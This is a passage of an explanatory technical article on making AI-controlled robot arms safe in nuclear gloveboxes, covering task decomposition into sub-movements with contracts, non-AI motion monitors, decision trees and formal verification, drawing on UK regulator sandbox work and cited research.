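# Task decomposition and non-AI motion monitors as safeguards for robot arms under learned control

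## The robotic glovebox and the case for checking each movement

A glovebox is a sealed container with gloves built into its walls, so that a technician outside can handle radioactive material while the box keeps the dust in. The nuclear industry relies on these boxes but has too few people to work at them, because training is slow and expensive. Some British engineers therefore want robot arms to do the job. *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics; an experience-informed review of applying SACE* (Mulvana, Marsland et al., 2024) describes a glovebox with two arms that would identify a radioactive sample, cut it, clean it and package it. (SACE is a method for arguing that an autonomous system is safe.) The box and the arms are real hardware for low-activity samples, but the AI that would run them was hypothetical. A wrong motion could breach the box, for example if an arm carried its load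 into its own mounting frame.

Designers want AI in a robotic glovebox because samples differ in size, shape and material. A conventional robot program repeats movements that an engineer set in advance, while a trained model can respond to a sample that nobody described beforehand. However, engineers cannot verify a trained model the way they verify ordinary software. One response is to let the model propose motions and put the safeguards outside it. Designers divide the task into small movements and use human-readable logic to control their order. They then add a separate system, without machine learning, that checks each motion before the arm makes it. British nuclear regulators and companies discussed this design in 2023, and researchers now test related designs on general-purpose robot models.

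Practice at nuclear sites is at an earlier stage. According to Sellafield Ltd's July 2025 news story *RrOBO*, a team at Sellafield had just become the first in the world to run a robot arm inside an active nuclear glovebox. Operators controlled the arm remotely, and the story doesn't mention AI.

### From camera image to motion command

A manipulator is a whole robot arm, including its joints, its controller and the tool or gripper at its end. A learned controller is a trained model that proposes the manipulator's motions. The model, typically a neural network, receives camera images as grids of numbers, often together with the current joint angles. It uses a very large set of internal weights to turn these inputs into a few numbers that specify a movement, such as how many millimetres to move forward or down, how far to turn the wrist, and whether to open or close the gripper. One such commanded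 step, with its direction and size, is a motion vector. Ordinary control software converts it into motor commands, the arm moves, and the loop starts again with new images. The weights were not written by a programmer but adjusted by a training procedure until the outputs resembled human demonstrations or scored well in practice runs.

*Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning* (Imrie and Stefanakos, 2025) describes a controller that a University of York team set up for glovebox work. The setup has an industrial arm with a two-finger gripper between two 3D cameras, 3D-printed "fuel pellets", and a makeshift glass wall added to create visual problems. The controller learns from a great many scored practice attempts (reinforcement learning), so the team trains it in a simulator. Someone must therefore also show, as part of the safety case, that the simulated physics and glovebox are close enough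 to the real ones.

Much research on general-purpose arms now uses vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA is a learned controller that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the vial in the tray", into robot motions. The same model can attempt many tasks when only the instruction changes.

Many VLAs output their motions in action chunks, which are short runs of motions produced at once. The arm carries out some or all of a chunk before the model's next output takes over. If a chunk holds 50 motions and the arm makes 50 a second, by the end of the chunk the arm is acting on an image that is a second old, and a dropped sample can roll a fair distance in that time. How an arm should execute its chunks was still a research question in 2026. *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) adapts the chunking while the model runs,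 and *PACE* (2026) makes execution depend on the phase of the task. *ChunkAct* (2026) takes chunking into "agentic robotics" and cites a work on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, in robotic manipulation.

The choice among these models matters little for this design. Each one outputs motion vectors, which a separate system can check without any information about the model that produced them.

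### Why testing alone falls short

Engineers normally gain confidence in a program by comparing it with a complete specification, which gives the right output for every input. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study by the safety consultancy for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), explains why they usually can't do this for AI. People tend to use AI for tasks that nobody can fully specify, because a programmer could probably turn a complete specification into ordinary code. The training data serve as the specification instead, and nobody can be sure that they match what the designers meant.

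Testing does not solve this problem. The number of possible colour images just 224 pixels on a side has more than 362,000 digits, so no laboratory will try them all. A thermostat program also has more possible inputs than anyone will test, but an engineer can see from its code that it treats 20.1 and 20.2 degrees alike. An AI model's output is often what Adelard calls a poorly behaved function of its inputs, with odd results in unexpected places, so an engineer can infer little from good behaviour at two test points about the points in between. An arm might grasp a sample correctly in a thousand trials and miss it when a reflection falls across the glass.

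A statistical claim is easier to support, but it still requires a lot of testing. If an arm makes *n* independent test motions without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. To support a rate below one in a million, a laboratory would need about three million motions without a failure. Successive motions in the same task are not independent, so the real requirement is higher. The result also applies only to the version tested, under conditions like those of the test. As Adelard points out, a change to the training data can alter a model's behaviour on any input, including inputs that it used to handle well. A laboratory that retrains the model to fix one bad grasp must therefore start the count again.

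Testing is still useful, but a safety case for the glovebox also needs some support that does not rest on the model's test record.

### What the regulators discussed

ONR and the Environment Agency, two of the main regulators of UK nuclear sites, mostly set goals and leave the operator to show that its plant meets them. Showing this is hard when a technology has little track record. In 2023 the two regulators completed a trial of a regulatory sandbox, a set of workshops in which regulators and industry work through a proposed use of a technology and the evidence it would need. ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* records a government grant of £170,950. An industry forum for control and instrumentation added money to hire Adelard, which drafted mock safety cases for the participants to challenge.

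Those participants came from site licensees and operators, their contractors and the regulators. ONR and the Environment Agency also thank Sellafield Ltd, EDF Energy, Rolls Royce, the UK Atomic Energy Authority and five universities, among others, for their part in the project as a whole in their final report, *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*. The workshops covered two applications, the inspection of plant structures and the robotic glovebox. Mulvana and colleagues supplied their safety case for the glovebox as an input.

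The participants considered two ways of running the glovebox. In the first, a human operates the arms remotely and the AI provides haptic feedback, forces felt through the controls, to prevent collisions and other dangerous behaviour. In the second, the AI carries out the task itself while a human supervises remotely. Checking each motion matters most in the second arrangement, because the AI needs a safeguard itself instead of acting as one for a human operator.

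The report proposes such a check in two sentences, without defining its terms. It recommends that designers use systems engineering and decision trees to break down tasks such as robotic movements. A decision tree is a branching set of explicit tests, used here to select the next small movement. The report also suggests that systems without AI could confirm movements "on a vector-by-vector basis" instead of through a global positioning check. Presumably, a global check would establish where the arm is in the box as a whole, while a vector-by-vector check would examine each commanded step by itself, ideally before the arm takes it.

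The participants discussed such a monitor but did not build or test one. ONR and the Environment Agency state that their findings are not formal regulatory positions. The proposal is one of several ideas about the wider system; another is a containment strong enough to withstand the arm's worst blow. The suggestion comes from well-placed people, but it has to be judged on the argument for it and on experiments elsewhere.

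ONR's next sandbox, which ended in March 2026, examined image analysis rather than robot control, so it did not take the idea further. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) covers models that read weld radiographs or characterise nuclear waste. These models learn from labelled examples, perform one task and stay fixed after training. One waste example does have a similar structure. A learned model picks out certain items by sight, with a detection performance of about 80%, and a non-AI gamma detector then verifies their radioactivity. As ONR describes it, the detector checks what the model has selected, so it would not by itself catch an item that the model overlooked.

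ONR again says that it is not taking a formal position, but it summarises research that it commissioned. According to that research, nobody has yet found suitable ways to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences, but AI combined with non-AI technology can work in a wide range of nuclear applications. These findings are encouraging for the general approach, but they are not evidence about robot arms in particular.

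### The argument in six premises

The argument for the design uses four terms. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm if circumstances are bad enough, such as an arm moving fast towards the wall of the box. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. A safety function is a job that some part of the system must do to keep a hazard from causing harm, such as stopping the arm before it reaches the wall. A monitor is a part that observes another part's output and intervenes when that output breaks a rule. The monitor in this design is non-AI, meaning that it contains no machine learning and uses fixed rules to accept, refuse or alter each proposed motion.

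The two sentences from 2023 leave the reasoning unstated. Written out, it needs six premises:

1. The task divides into sub-movements, which are bounded parts such as "travel to the sample", each with stated conditions for its start and its end.
2. Logic that people can inspect decides the order of the sub-movements.
3. The non-AI monitor checks every motion, and checks it correctly, before the arm makes it.
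4. When the monitor refuses a motion, the arm, its load and their surroundings reach a safe state, meaning a condition that the system can hold without causing harm.
5. The monitor does not fail together with the learned controller.
6. The checks cover the hazards that matter.

If all six hold, the risk from the arm has an upper bound that does not depend on the learned controller being good.

Even when a monitor checks every motion, the argument needs its first two premises because the same motion can be harmless at one moment and dangerous at another. Pressing a blade downwards is correct during a cut but dangerous while the arm is travelling. A monitor with a single set of limits would have to allow blade pressure throughout the task or forbid it entirely. Dividing the task into sub-movements lets the designers set tight limits for travelling and different ones for cutting. If the learned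 controller could freely choose which sub-movement is in force, an error could switch the arm to its loosest limits at the worst time, so the choice belongs to logic that an engineer can read and test.

The third premise looks the most doubtful, but the argument only requires the monitor to judge whether a motion is harmful, not whether it is correct. Adelard points out that AI performs tasks nobody can specify fully, so a non-AI system is unlikely to be able to work out the correct output for every input. If it could, the operator would use that system instead of the AI. This objection is sound against a monitor that has to judge correctness, but avoiding harm can be a simpler task. Finding the best grip on an irregular sample may take a trained model, while keeping the gripper 50 millimetres from the wall takes geometry and a reliable measurement of the arm's position.

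This reply is stronger for some hazards than for others. Cutting the wrong object could also be dangerous, and a monitor can prevent that only if it can tell the objects apart, which is the task that required AI in the first place. Adelard also warns that if a fully autonomous system's monitor cannot judge a planned sequence of actions, it could react only once the system had entered an unsafe state. Checking single motions within short sub-movements is meant to avoid this problem, because a single motion is much easier to judge than a plan. It works to the extent that harm shows up in individual motions. A series of permitted motions could still lead to a harmful result, which the conditions at the end of each sub-movement have to rule out.

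The bound itself takes only simple arithmetic. Harm during a task can come about through a harmful motion that the monitor accepts, through a refusal that ends badly, or through a hazard that the checks never covered. Call the probabilities of these *a*, *r* and *u*. Then

P(harm) ≤ *a* + *r* + *u*.

The sum does not rely on the controller's skill, provided that each term holds for whatever the controller might propose. In the worst case, all 10,000 motions in a task are harmful. If the monitor wrongly accepts one harmful motion in a million, *a* is then at most 10,000 × 0.000001, or 1%. A good controller would bring the actual risk far below that, but the safety case would not depend on it. ONR and the Environment Agency similarly recommend that users assume the AI fails, with probability 1, wherever the consequences could be significant, because the workshops found no way to quantify its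 reliability.

The one-in-a-million figure has to describe how the monitor performs when the controller is wrong, which is why the fifth premise matters. If both rely on the same camera and the lens fogs up, the controller may propose a harmful motion just when the monitor cannot recognise it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it could make a monitor with an excellent average record nearly useless when the controller is wrong.

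Even if every premise holds, the conclusion is only about harm, not about whether the arm gets any work done. Adelard remarks that a system with safe limits on its output would stay safe if a random number generator replaced the AI. In the glovebox, a strict monitor would keep blocking the generator's commands, and the samples would go uncut. UK law requires operators to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable, so an operator would still have to show why a learned controller is preferable to a conventional one.

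## Dividing a task into sub-movements with stated conditions

The first of the six premises is that a task such as packaging a sample divides into sub-movements. Each sub-movement has a contract, with a condition that must hold before it starts and a guarantee that applies if the condition holds. For "travel to the sample", the condition might be that the gripper is open and empty, and the guarantee might be that the arm stays at least 50 millimetres from the walls and stops just above the sample.

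A motion vector is much smaller than a sub-movement. An arm that makes 50 motions a second uses 100 motion vectors in two seconds of travel, and none of them has its own contract. A skill is a reusable ability, such as grasping. A robot might use the same grasping skill to pick up a radioactive sample and a saw, but these would be separate sub-movements because they allow different forces and leave the arm in different conditions. Showing that a robot can grasp objects doesn't establish when a grasp may begin or what will be true once it ends.

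A learned controller's output may not line up with the boundaries between sub-movements. An action chunk of 50 motions might begin half a second before the arm reaches the sample and continue into the grasp. The system would then have to discard the rest of the chunk at the boundary, or check those motions against the limits for grasping instead of those for travel.

### How NIST divided robot tasks

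Engineers were dividing robot tasks by level and time scale decades before VLAs existed. *A Real-Time Control System Methodology for Developing Intelligent Control Systems* (Quintero and Barbera, 1992) describes an approach that began at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the late 1970s and arranges a machine's control in levels. At the bottom, the servo level turns commands into voltages and currents for the motors. The primitive level sends the servo level "move" commands at regular intervals and handles the machine's dynamics. Above that, the elementary-move level plans collision-free paths, and the machine level coordinates all the parts of one machine. Higher levels coordinate groups of machines and people.

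Each level works on a time scale roughly ten times longer than the level below. If the servo level worked in steps of a millisecond, the next three would work in steps of about a hundredth of a second, a tenth of a second and a second. A second rule of thumb limits each plan to about ten decisions. Both rules are mainly for the engineers' benefit, because Quintero and Barbera rank human understanding of the design above efficient software.

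In these terms, a motion vector belongs to the primitive level and a sub-movement roughly to the elementary-move level. Motion commands are sent at regular intervals, but the elementary-move level usually receives new commands when something happens in the machine's surroundings, so a sub-movement needs an end condition and not just a duration. A VLA can turn a machine-level instruction, such as "put the vial in the tray", directly into primitive-level motions, which leaves an engineer nothing in between to inspect. Dividing the task into sub-movements restores the elementary-move level.

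NIST and its partners applied the method to submarine manoeuvring, a coal-mining machine and postal handling systems, so engineers can almost certainly divide physical tasks in this way. However, Quintero and Barbera acknowledge that industry had been slow to adopt it. Their rules cover the size of a step and who commands it, but don't establish that the next step can safely start where the last one ended.

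### Finding the boundaries in the glovebox

To find the parts of a task, Quintero and Barbera ask an engineer and an expert in the work to write a scenario, which is a narrative of what should happen when all goes well, in exceptional conditions and in emergencies. Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE), the safety-case method that Mulvana and colleagues applied to the robotic glovebox, also begins with scenarios. SACE comes from a programme at the University of York, and the first three of its eight stages lead from scenarios to requirements.

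In the first stage, the engineers describe where the system will work, what it can do by itself and which operating scenarios it will meet. Mulvana and colleagues excluded equipment failures from these scenarios and covered them in a separate, conventional analysis. They also left results such as "the robot collides with an object" for later, because these are consequences of decisions.

In the second stage, the engineers treat each operating scenario as a decision point and list the system's options. They then compare the real state of the world with the system's estimate of it. For example, an arm carrying a sample might continue on its path or stop. Continuing is harmless if the system correctly classifies the path as clear, but hazardous if the system classifies the path as clear when the mounting frame is in the way. The engineers look for such mismatches at every decision point and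 rate each outcome by severity, which separates dangerous outcomes from those that only waste time. In the glovebox, the harm to people ranged from cuts to direct radiation exposure after a complete system failure.

In the third stage, Mulvana and colleagues turn the serious cases into requirements. For the mounting-frame hazard, they require the arm to keep a safe separation from the frame while travelling. In their other example, the arm continues grasping a radioactive object with the wrong end effector (the tool or gripper at the end of the arm). This could damage the object or spread contamination inside the box, so they require the correct end effector to be attached when the arm grasps.

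These two requirements belong in different parts of a contract. Separation from the frame must hold throughout the travel, so the monitor should enforce it as a limit on every motion, once someone has defined "safe" as a number. The right end effector must be in place before the grasp starts, since it's too late to change it once the fingers are around the sample. The requirement's wording, "when grasping", doesn't specify this timing. Mulvana and colleagues warn more generally that a poor definition can lead directly to an incorrect safety requirement.

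The analysis grew too large for the project. Even ten decision points with four options each, under five environmental conditions and with the system's belief either right or wrong, would give 10 × 4 × 5 × 2 = 400 cases. The glovebox also had so many possible uses that Mulvana and colleagues limited the work to four tasks: travelling to a destination, grasping an object, preparing to cut a sample, and classifying objects. They did not analyse the hazards of some other tasks, but they argue that this matters little because travelling and grasping are representative of many activities. This argument is reasonable for individual sub-movements but weaker for the transitions between them, because an analysis of travelling and grasping cannot show whether a grasp leaves the sample in a fit state for a later step that nobody has examined.

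Mulvana and colleagues also could not show that they had found every hazard within the four. SACE has no procedure for checking that engineers have considered all the relevant environmental conditions, so they relied on peer review. According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety Assurance* (2026), SACE also encourages engineers to cover many scenarios in simulation but gives little guidance on how to do it. Relying on reviewers is common practice. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) bases the completeness of a hazard analysis on continuous review by suitable people, both during design and at fixed points after deployment. Reviewers of the glovebox have an easier job than most because its operators control the pressure, humidity and lighting, but they can still only point out a missing hazard if they think of it themselves.

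Mulvana and colleagues estimated that the project was about 40% complete. They had finished the first two stages and were writing requirements in the third, with the work on design, failures and verification still to come. They expected the extra safety case for the AI to roughly double the time spent on safety assurance, at least at first, but they also found that simple predefined behaviour could replace many of the autonomous decisions. There is little later news. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Hume, 2024), a November slide presentation from the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), still listed the glovebox safety case as a "development" and gave no results. *Deployments*, a page from RAICo, the robotics collaboration behind the project, reports that a prototype glovebox called RoBox passed from functional testing at Culham to UKAEA's Material Research Facility. RAICo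 presents this as a success for remote handling, so it does not show that anyone has completed the safety case for an AI-controlled box.

### Joining four contracts

Suppose an arm must travel to a sample, grasp it, lift it and place it in a tray. This short chain shows what the contracts have to do. The figures below are illustrative.

| Sub-movement | Must hold at the start | Must hold throughout | Guaranteed at the end |
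|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | Gripper open and empty; correct end effector attached | 50 mm clearance from walls and frame | Gripper open and still, 30 mm above the sample; correct end effector attached |
| Grasp | Gripper open and still, 30 mm above the sample; correct end effector attached | Grip force below 20 newtons | Both fingers touch the sample with at least 10 newtons; gripper carries its weight |
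| Lift | Sample held without slipping | Upward motion only, at up to 50 mm a second | Sample held without slipping, 100 mm above the bench |
| Place | Sample held without slipping | 50 mm clearance from walls and frame | Sample at rest in the tray; gripper open and clear of it |

Let *S* be the set of states in which a sub-movement may start, and *E* the set of states in which it may end. The chain holds together if every possible end of one sub-movement is a permitted start for the next:

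*E*(travel) ⊆ *S*(grasp), *E*(grasp) ⊆ *S*(lift), *E*(lift) ⊆ *S*(place).

If these three relations hold and each of the four sub-movements satisfies its contract, the whole chain is safe from any permitted start. Engineers then have to support seven small claims instead of one large claim about the complete task. However, each contract's guarantee must include every condition the next contract relies on, even if the sub-movement doesn't affect it. For example, travelling doesn't change which end effector the arm carries, but the guarantee for travel must still specify it, or the next contract has no basis for its start condition.

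Even if nobody can verify a learned controller, the logic around it can provide a guarantee. That logic can end the grasp step only when sensors confirm the end condition, and abandon the attempt after ten seconds. A poor controller would then fail to complete the grasp, which is a nuisance, but the arm would not start the lift with a bad grasp. This works as long as the sensors test for the conditions that matter.

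In the table, a grasp that meets its guarantee doesn't always meet the lift's requirements. Suppose the sample is dusty and slips down through the gripper at 2 millimetres a second, with 8 millimetres of finger still in contact. Both fingers touch the sample, the force is above 10 newtons and the gripper carries the weight, so the grasp has met its guarantee. But the lift requires a sample that isn't slipping. The slipping sample is therefore in *E*(grasp) but outside *S*(lift), so the second relation is false.

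If the system starts the lift anyway, the arm takes two seconds to raise the sample by 100 millimetres. The sample is still between the fingers, so a simple contact sensor would let the last sub-movement begin. Two seconds later the sample falls. The arm never moves too fast or comes too close to a wall, and testing each sub-movement separately, starting with a firmly held sample, would have found nothing wrong.

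Giving the lift a weaker start condition, such as two fingers in contact and 10 newtons of force, would make the join valid but the lift's own contract false, because the arm cannot keep hold of every sample that meets this condition. A repair has to address the slipping. For example, the arm could hold still for a second after the grasp while a camera or touch sensor measures how far the sample slides between the fingers. If the system accepts no more than half a millimetre, and the lift and the placing together take at most ten seconds, the sample will slide at most another 5 millimetres, provided the arm moves gently enough not to speed up the slipping. Just over 2 millimetres of contact would remain. The designer would then have to replace "without slipping" with this limit in the later contracts and add the ten-second deadline.

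### Proving the chain for learned controllers

Engineers can try to prove that a learned controller satisfies its contract, rather than rely on sensors at each join. In compositional verification, they prove a claim about each part, prove that the parts fit together, and derive a claim about the whole. Programmers have long used this approach on ordinary software. *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) applied it to a simulated F1/10, a small autonomous racing car.

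Ivanov and colleagues used racetracks made of five kinds of segment: a straight, two 90-degree turns and two 120-degree turns. They trained small neural networks to drive the segments and another set of networks to recognise which segment the car was in. They then had to prove that from every state in a segment's start region, the car reaches the end region in bounded time without hitting a wall. They also had to prove that every state in an end region lies in the start region of whatever segment comes next. If both hold, the car safely completes any track built from the five segments, however long. The proof allows for mistakes by the networks that recognise the segments.

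To check a turn, a verification program computes a set that contains every state the car could reach from its start region. The set is deliberately too large, so if it stays clear of the walls, the car does too. Over a long drive, the excess builds up until the set touches a wall that the car would miss. Dividing the drive into short segments prevents this, because the calculation starts afresh at each join.

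Any segment may follow any other, so there are 25 possible joins. Ivanov and colleagues covered them all by finding one small start region that worked for every segment. It was 8 centimetres wide and 24 centimetres long, and the car had to enter it at 2.4 metres a second with its heading correct to within about a quarter of a degree. They enlarged the regions slightly for the final proof. A robot arm could do something similar if each sub-movement ended in the same pose.

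The division also made training easier. Ivanov and colleagues trained single networks to drive one complete track, some of them several times larger than the networks trained on the divided task, and none finished a lap safely. This supports division but does not prove it necessary, since they acknowledge that a still larger network or a different reward might have worked.

The proof took a great deal of computing even for this simple car. Ivanov and colleagues split the start region of each turn into 1,000 pieces and checked them separately. The average piece took between 6 and 12 hours, depending on the turn, and some took more than 60. If each piece occupied one core of their 80-core machine, the four turns would have needed about 19 days. The neural networks accounted for only about 5% of that time. Much of the difficulty came from the car's laser sensor, because the program had to follow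 both possibilities whenever a beam could have hit either of two walls.

Neary, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems*, use contracts that allow for some failure. Each sub-task has entry conditions, exit conditions and a time limit, and its controller must reach the exit with at least a stated probability from every permitted entry. The exit conditions of one sub-task must lie wholly inside the entry conditions of any sub-task that can follow it. For a simple chain, the probabilities then multiply:

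P(task succeeds) ≥ *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

If four sub-tasks each succeed at least 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds at least 96% of the time. With twenty sub-tasks, that bound falls to 82%. These rates measure success rather than safety, because running out of time counts as a failure, just like an accident. For example, an arm that stops without completing a grasp has failed, even though it harmed no one.

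Neary and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated labyrinth with 12 sub-tasks, some of which led through rooms containing lava. The whole journey had to succeed with a probability of at least 95%. Their planner first chose the shortest route, which went past the lava and required a 97% success rate in one room. The controller for that room reached only 88% before its training budget ran out, because each action had a one-in-ten chance of having the effect of a different one. The planner then changed the requirements and trained controllers for a longer route without lava, which met the target. This took fewer than two million training steps, compared with about thirty million for a single controller. Neary and colleagues note that the comparison isn't fair, since the divided system received its entry and exit conditions in advance.

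The multiplication rule is a theorem, but Neary and colleagues estimated the numbers they put into it by running each controller 300 times from randomly chosen starts. They describe these figures as rough estimates. The runs also estimate the average success rate, while the contract concerns the success rate from the worst permitted start. Even 300 runs without a failure would only show, with 95% confidence, that the average failure rate is below about 1%. That may be enough for planning a route through a labyrinth, but a safety case for handling radioactive samples would need far stronger evidence.

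### From a simulated car to an arm in contact

This kind of proof is much harder for a real arm. The car's state consists of four numbers: two for position, one for heading and one for speed. An arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, and a loose sample adds twelve more numbers for its position, orientation and motion, for a total of 26. If engineers split each number's range into just ten intervals, they would have 10²⁶ cases to check.

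Cameras make verification even harder. Ivanov and colleagues reduced the car's laser scan from 1,081 beams to 21 because verification effort grows exponentially with the number of beams. A colour image only 224 pixels on a side contains more than 150,000 values.

Contact is another difficulty. In the car model, touching a wall counts as a crash, so the proof doesn't have to cover what happens afterwards, but an arm has to touch the sample to do its job. When a finger touches the sample, the forces change abruptly, and what follows depends on friction and on which finger touched first. A verification program would have to follow each possibility separately, much as it did with the laser beams, and would need a reliable model of friction on a dusty surface. Both studies also took place entirely in simulation.

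Travelling is therefore the part of the glovebox task that comes closest to what Ivanov and colleagues proved. The arm should touch nothing on the way, and engineers know the equations for its joints well. For grasping and cutting, a safety case would have to rely more on measured success rates and on tests between sub-movements, such as waiting one second to check whether the sample slips. Such a wait is easy to add after a grasp, when the arm can hold still. Finding a suitable moment during a cut is much harder, because the blade may catch and slip many times before the sub-movement ends.

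## Decision trees that choose the next sub-movement

The second premise is that people can inspect the logic that decides the order of the sub-movements. The ONR/Environment Agency report recommends decision trees for breaking down a robot's task, but engineers use the term for several different things.

In a decision tree, each internal node is a yes/no test and each leaf is an action. The software starts at the root and follows the branch for each test's answer until it reaches a leaf. *A principled analysis of Behavior Trees and their generalisations* (2020) compares the structure to a set of if-then statements.

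An engineer can write such a tree by hand, or a training program can build one from data by choosing the tests that best reproduce recorded decisions. A tree built from data may have thousands of nodes. Safety analysts use event trees and fault trees, which look similar but don't control the arm. An event tree starts from a mishap, such as a dropped sample, and branches on whether each safeguard works. A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Both can help engineers decide which tests a glovebox needs.

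A hand-written tree suits the glovebox best. Mulvana and colleagues note that glovebox technicians follow strict procedures, and those procedures already set much of the order of steps a robot would follow.

### Memory and retries

A plain decision tree has no memory, so each time it runs, its choice depends only on the current inputs. A state machine records the current step, such as "lifting", and has rules for moving to another step. If the sample slips out of the gripper during a lift, a tree selects grasping again because the grip test now fails. A state machine does this only if an engineer wrote a transition from lifting back to grasping, and ten steps have 90 possible transitions. However, if the grasp never works, a plain tree will keep selecting it forever unless the designer adds a count of failed attempts to the inputs.

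Behaviour trees have a built-in way to handle failure. The root sends out signals called ticks, and each part that receives one returns "success", "failure" or "running". Another part of the tree can respond to a failure by retrying or calling an operator. In *From Dialogue to Execution* (2026), a robot inserts a strawberry correctly on 30% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in three is about 66%.

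Colledanchise and Ögren (2017) prove in *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* that every decision tree has an equivalent behaviour tree. Their example is a robot that chooses between working and recharging based on its battery level and the urgency of the task. An engineer can therefore start with a simple decision tree and convert it later if the task needs retries, although anything added will need its own checks.

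### Checking a glovebox tree path by path

Suppose the arm has reached a sample and a tree must choose what happens next. It tests whether the vision system has identified the sample, whether the correct tool is attached, whether the path to the tray is clear, and whether sensors confirm a grip. Every "no" leads straight to a leaf, which gives five paths:

| Answers along the path | Next sub-movement | Combinations covered |
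|---|---|---|
| Sample not identified | Hold still and take new images | 8 |
| Sample identified; wrong tool | Change the tool | 4 |
| Sample identified; correct tool; path blocked | Hold still and call the operator | 2 |
| Sample identified; correct tool; path clear; no grip | Grasp | 1 |
| Sample identified; correct tool; path clear; grip confirmed | Lift | 1 |

A set of *n* yes/no tests has up to 2ⁿ combinations of answers, so four tests allow up to 16 and ten allow up to 1,024. A tree that branched fully at every test would need a leaf for each combination. With ten tests, a tree built like the one above would have only eleven paths, which an engineer can easily read one by one.

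Reading the paths reveals a mistake in the "wrong tool" path, which always leads to a tool change. That path covers four combinations, and in two of them the gripper is already holding a sample, so the arm would try to park its gripper in the tool rack with radioactive material between the fingers. The designer can fix this by adding a grip test after "wrong tool". If the gripper is holding something, the arm stays still and calls the operator; otherwise it changes the tool.

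A program called a solver can run the same check on trees too large to read. The engineer writes the forbidden situation as a formula, and the solver searches for answers that make it true. In the original tree, the arm changes its tool while holding a sample whenever

identified ∧ ¬correct tool ∧ held,

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The solver finds a solution at once (yes, no, yes), and this counterexample shows the engineer what to repair. After the repair, the path to "change the tool" also requires that nothing is held, so the formula becomes

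identified ∧ ¬correct tool ∧ ¬held ∧ held.

The formula has no solution because it requires a sample to be both held and not held. This proves that no path in the tree leads to the forbidden action.

Some rules, such as never lifting a sample twice without placing it in between, apply to a series of decisions. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) describes how engineers "unroll" a system to check such rules. They make one copy of the formula for each time step and link the copies with a model of how each action changes the system's state. Twenty decisions with 16 combinations each allow about 10²⁴ sequences, but a solver need not list them all, because a single contradiction can rule out many. The proof depends on the model being accurate. If the model assumes that a grasp always holds, the solver will never find the sequence in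 which the sample slips.

### Trees extracted from trained models

Sometimes nobody can write the tree, perhaps because the best order of sub-movements depends on details that experts recognise but can't put into words. A neural network could learn the order, but people could not inspect its logic. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which copies a trained network's decisions into a tree.

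VIPER first records the network's actions in many situations and trains a tree to reproduce them. The tree then performs the task itself and sometimes reaches situations that the network would have avoided. VIPER adds the network's actions in those situations to the data and trains a new tree, giving extra weight to situations in which a wrong action would hurt performance the most. It repeats this for a set number of rounds and keeps the best tree.

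For the video game Pong, this produced a tree with 769 nodes that matched the network's perfect score, while an older method without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes. Bastani and colleagues also extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong whose physics they knew exactly. It played perfectly in tests, but a solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. They added one test at the top of the tree, and the solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses. The whole check took less than five seconds. The original network did not have this fault, so the tree was not an exact copy. A proof about an extracted tree therefore applies only if the tree makes the decisions when the robot runs.

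A proof can also cover too short a time. For the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, Bastani and colleagues proved safety for only the first ten steps. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) checked six tree-based controllers with near-perfect scores on this task. All six passed for ten steps, but none could be proved safe for 200. One failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting positions, so a test of 1,000 runs would have had about a 0.01% chance of finding the fault. Retraining trees on the situations that led to failure raised the average proved length from about 64 steps to at least 93, by which point most runs had run out of memory. A cart and pole have only four state variables, far fewer than an arm with a loose sample.

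A tree that only chooses the next sub-movement is easier to verify than one that controls the arm directly, because its inputs can be a few yes/no answers instead of the arm's full physical state. Trees are also better suited to choosing movements than to controlling them continuously. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that a tree copied from a smooth controller jumps between fixed levels of force and can't hold a pole perfectly still. Such jumps could make an arm jerk, but the choice between grasping and lifting has no intermediate values anyway.

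Extracted trees can still grow too large to inspect. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, copied networks for simulated drones into trees with about 1,800 tests each. The trees made the same choice as the networks 97.9% of the time, so a tree would differ from its network about once in every 50 decisions. The drones satisfied 16 of the 18 properties checked, including all five on safety. Someone can trace a single decision through a tree of this size, but *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that deep trees are not really interpretable, because people cannot carry out the computation themselves. For such large trees, the second premise depends on the solver's proof rather than on human inspection.

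Results on real arms are scarcer. For *ConceptTree*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a tree on expert choices instead of having it copy a network. A neural network first turns each camera image into scores for statements such as "bread inside microwave", and a tree at most seven levels deep then selects the next skill. On average, the system got through about 95% of the task before its first wrong choice when storing fruit and snacks, 85% when heating bread, 95% when preparing a cola and 37% when brewing coffee.

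These figures come from a version that also used the scores from the previous step. Without them, the result for heating bread fell to 36%, because the task repeats some skills and a single image doesn't always show what the arm has already done. A general vision-language model that chose skills directly did worse on all four tasks, so a tree that people can inspect isn't necessarily less accurate. But these results don't prove safety, and the coffee result is far too low for a glovebox.

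### The right branch for the wrong object

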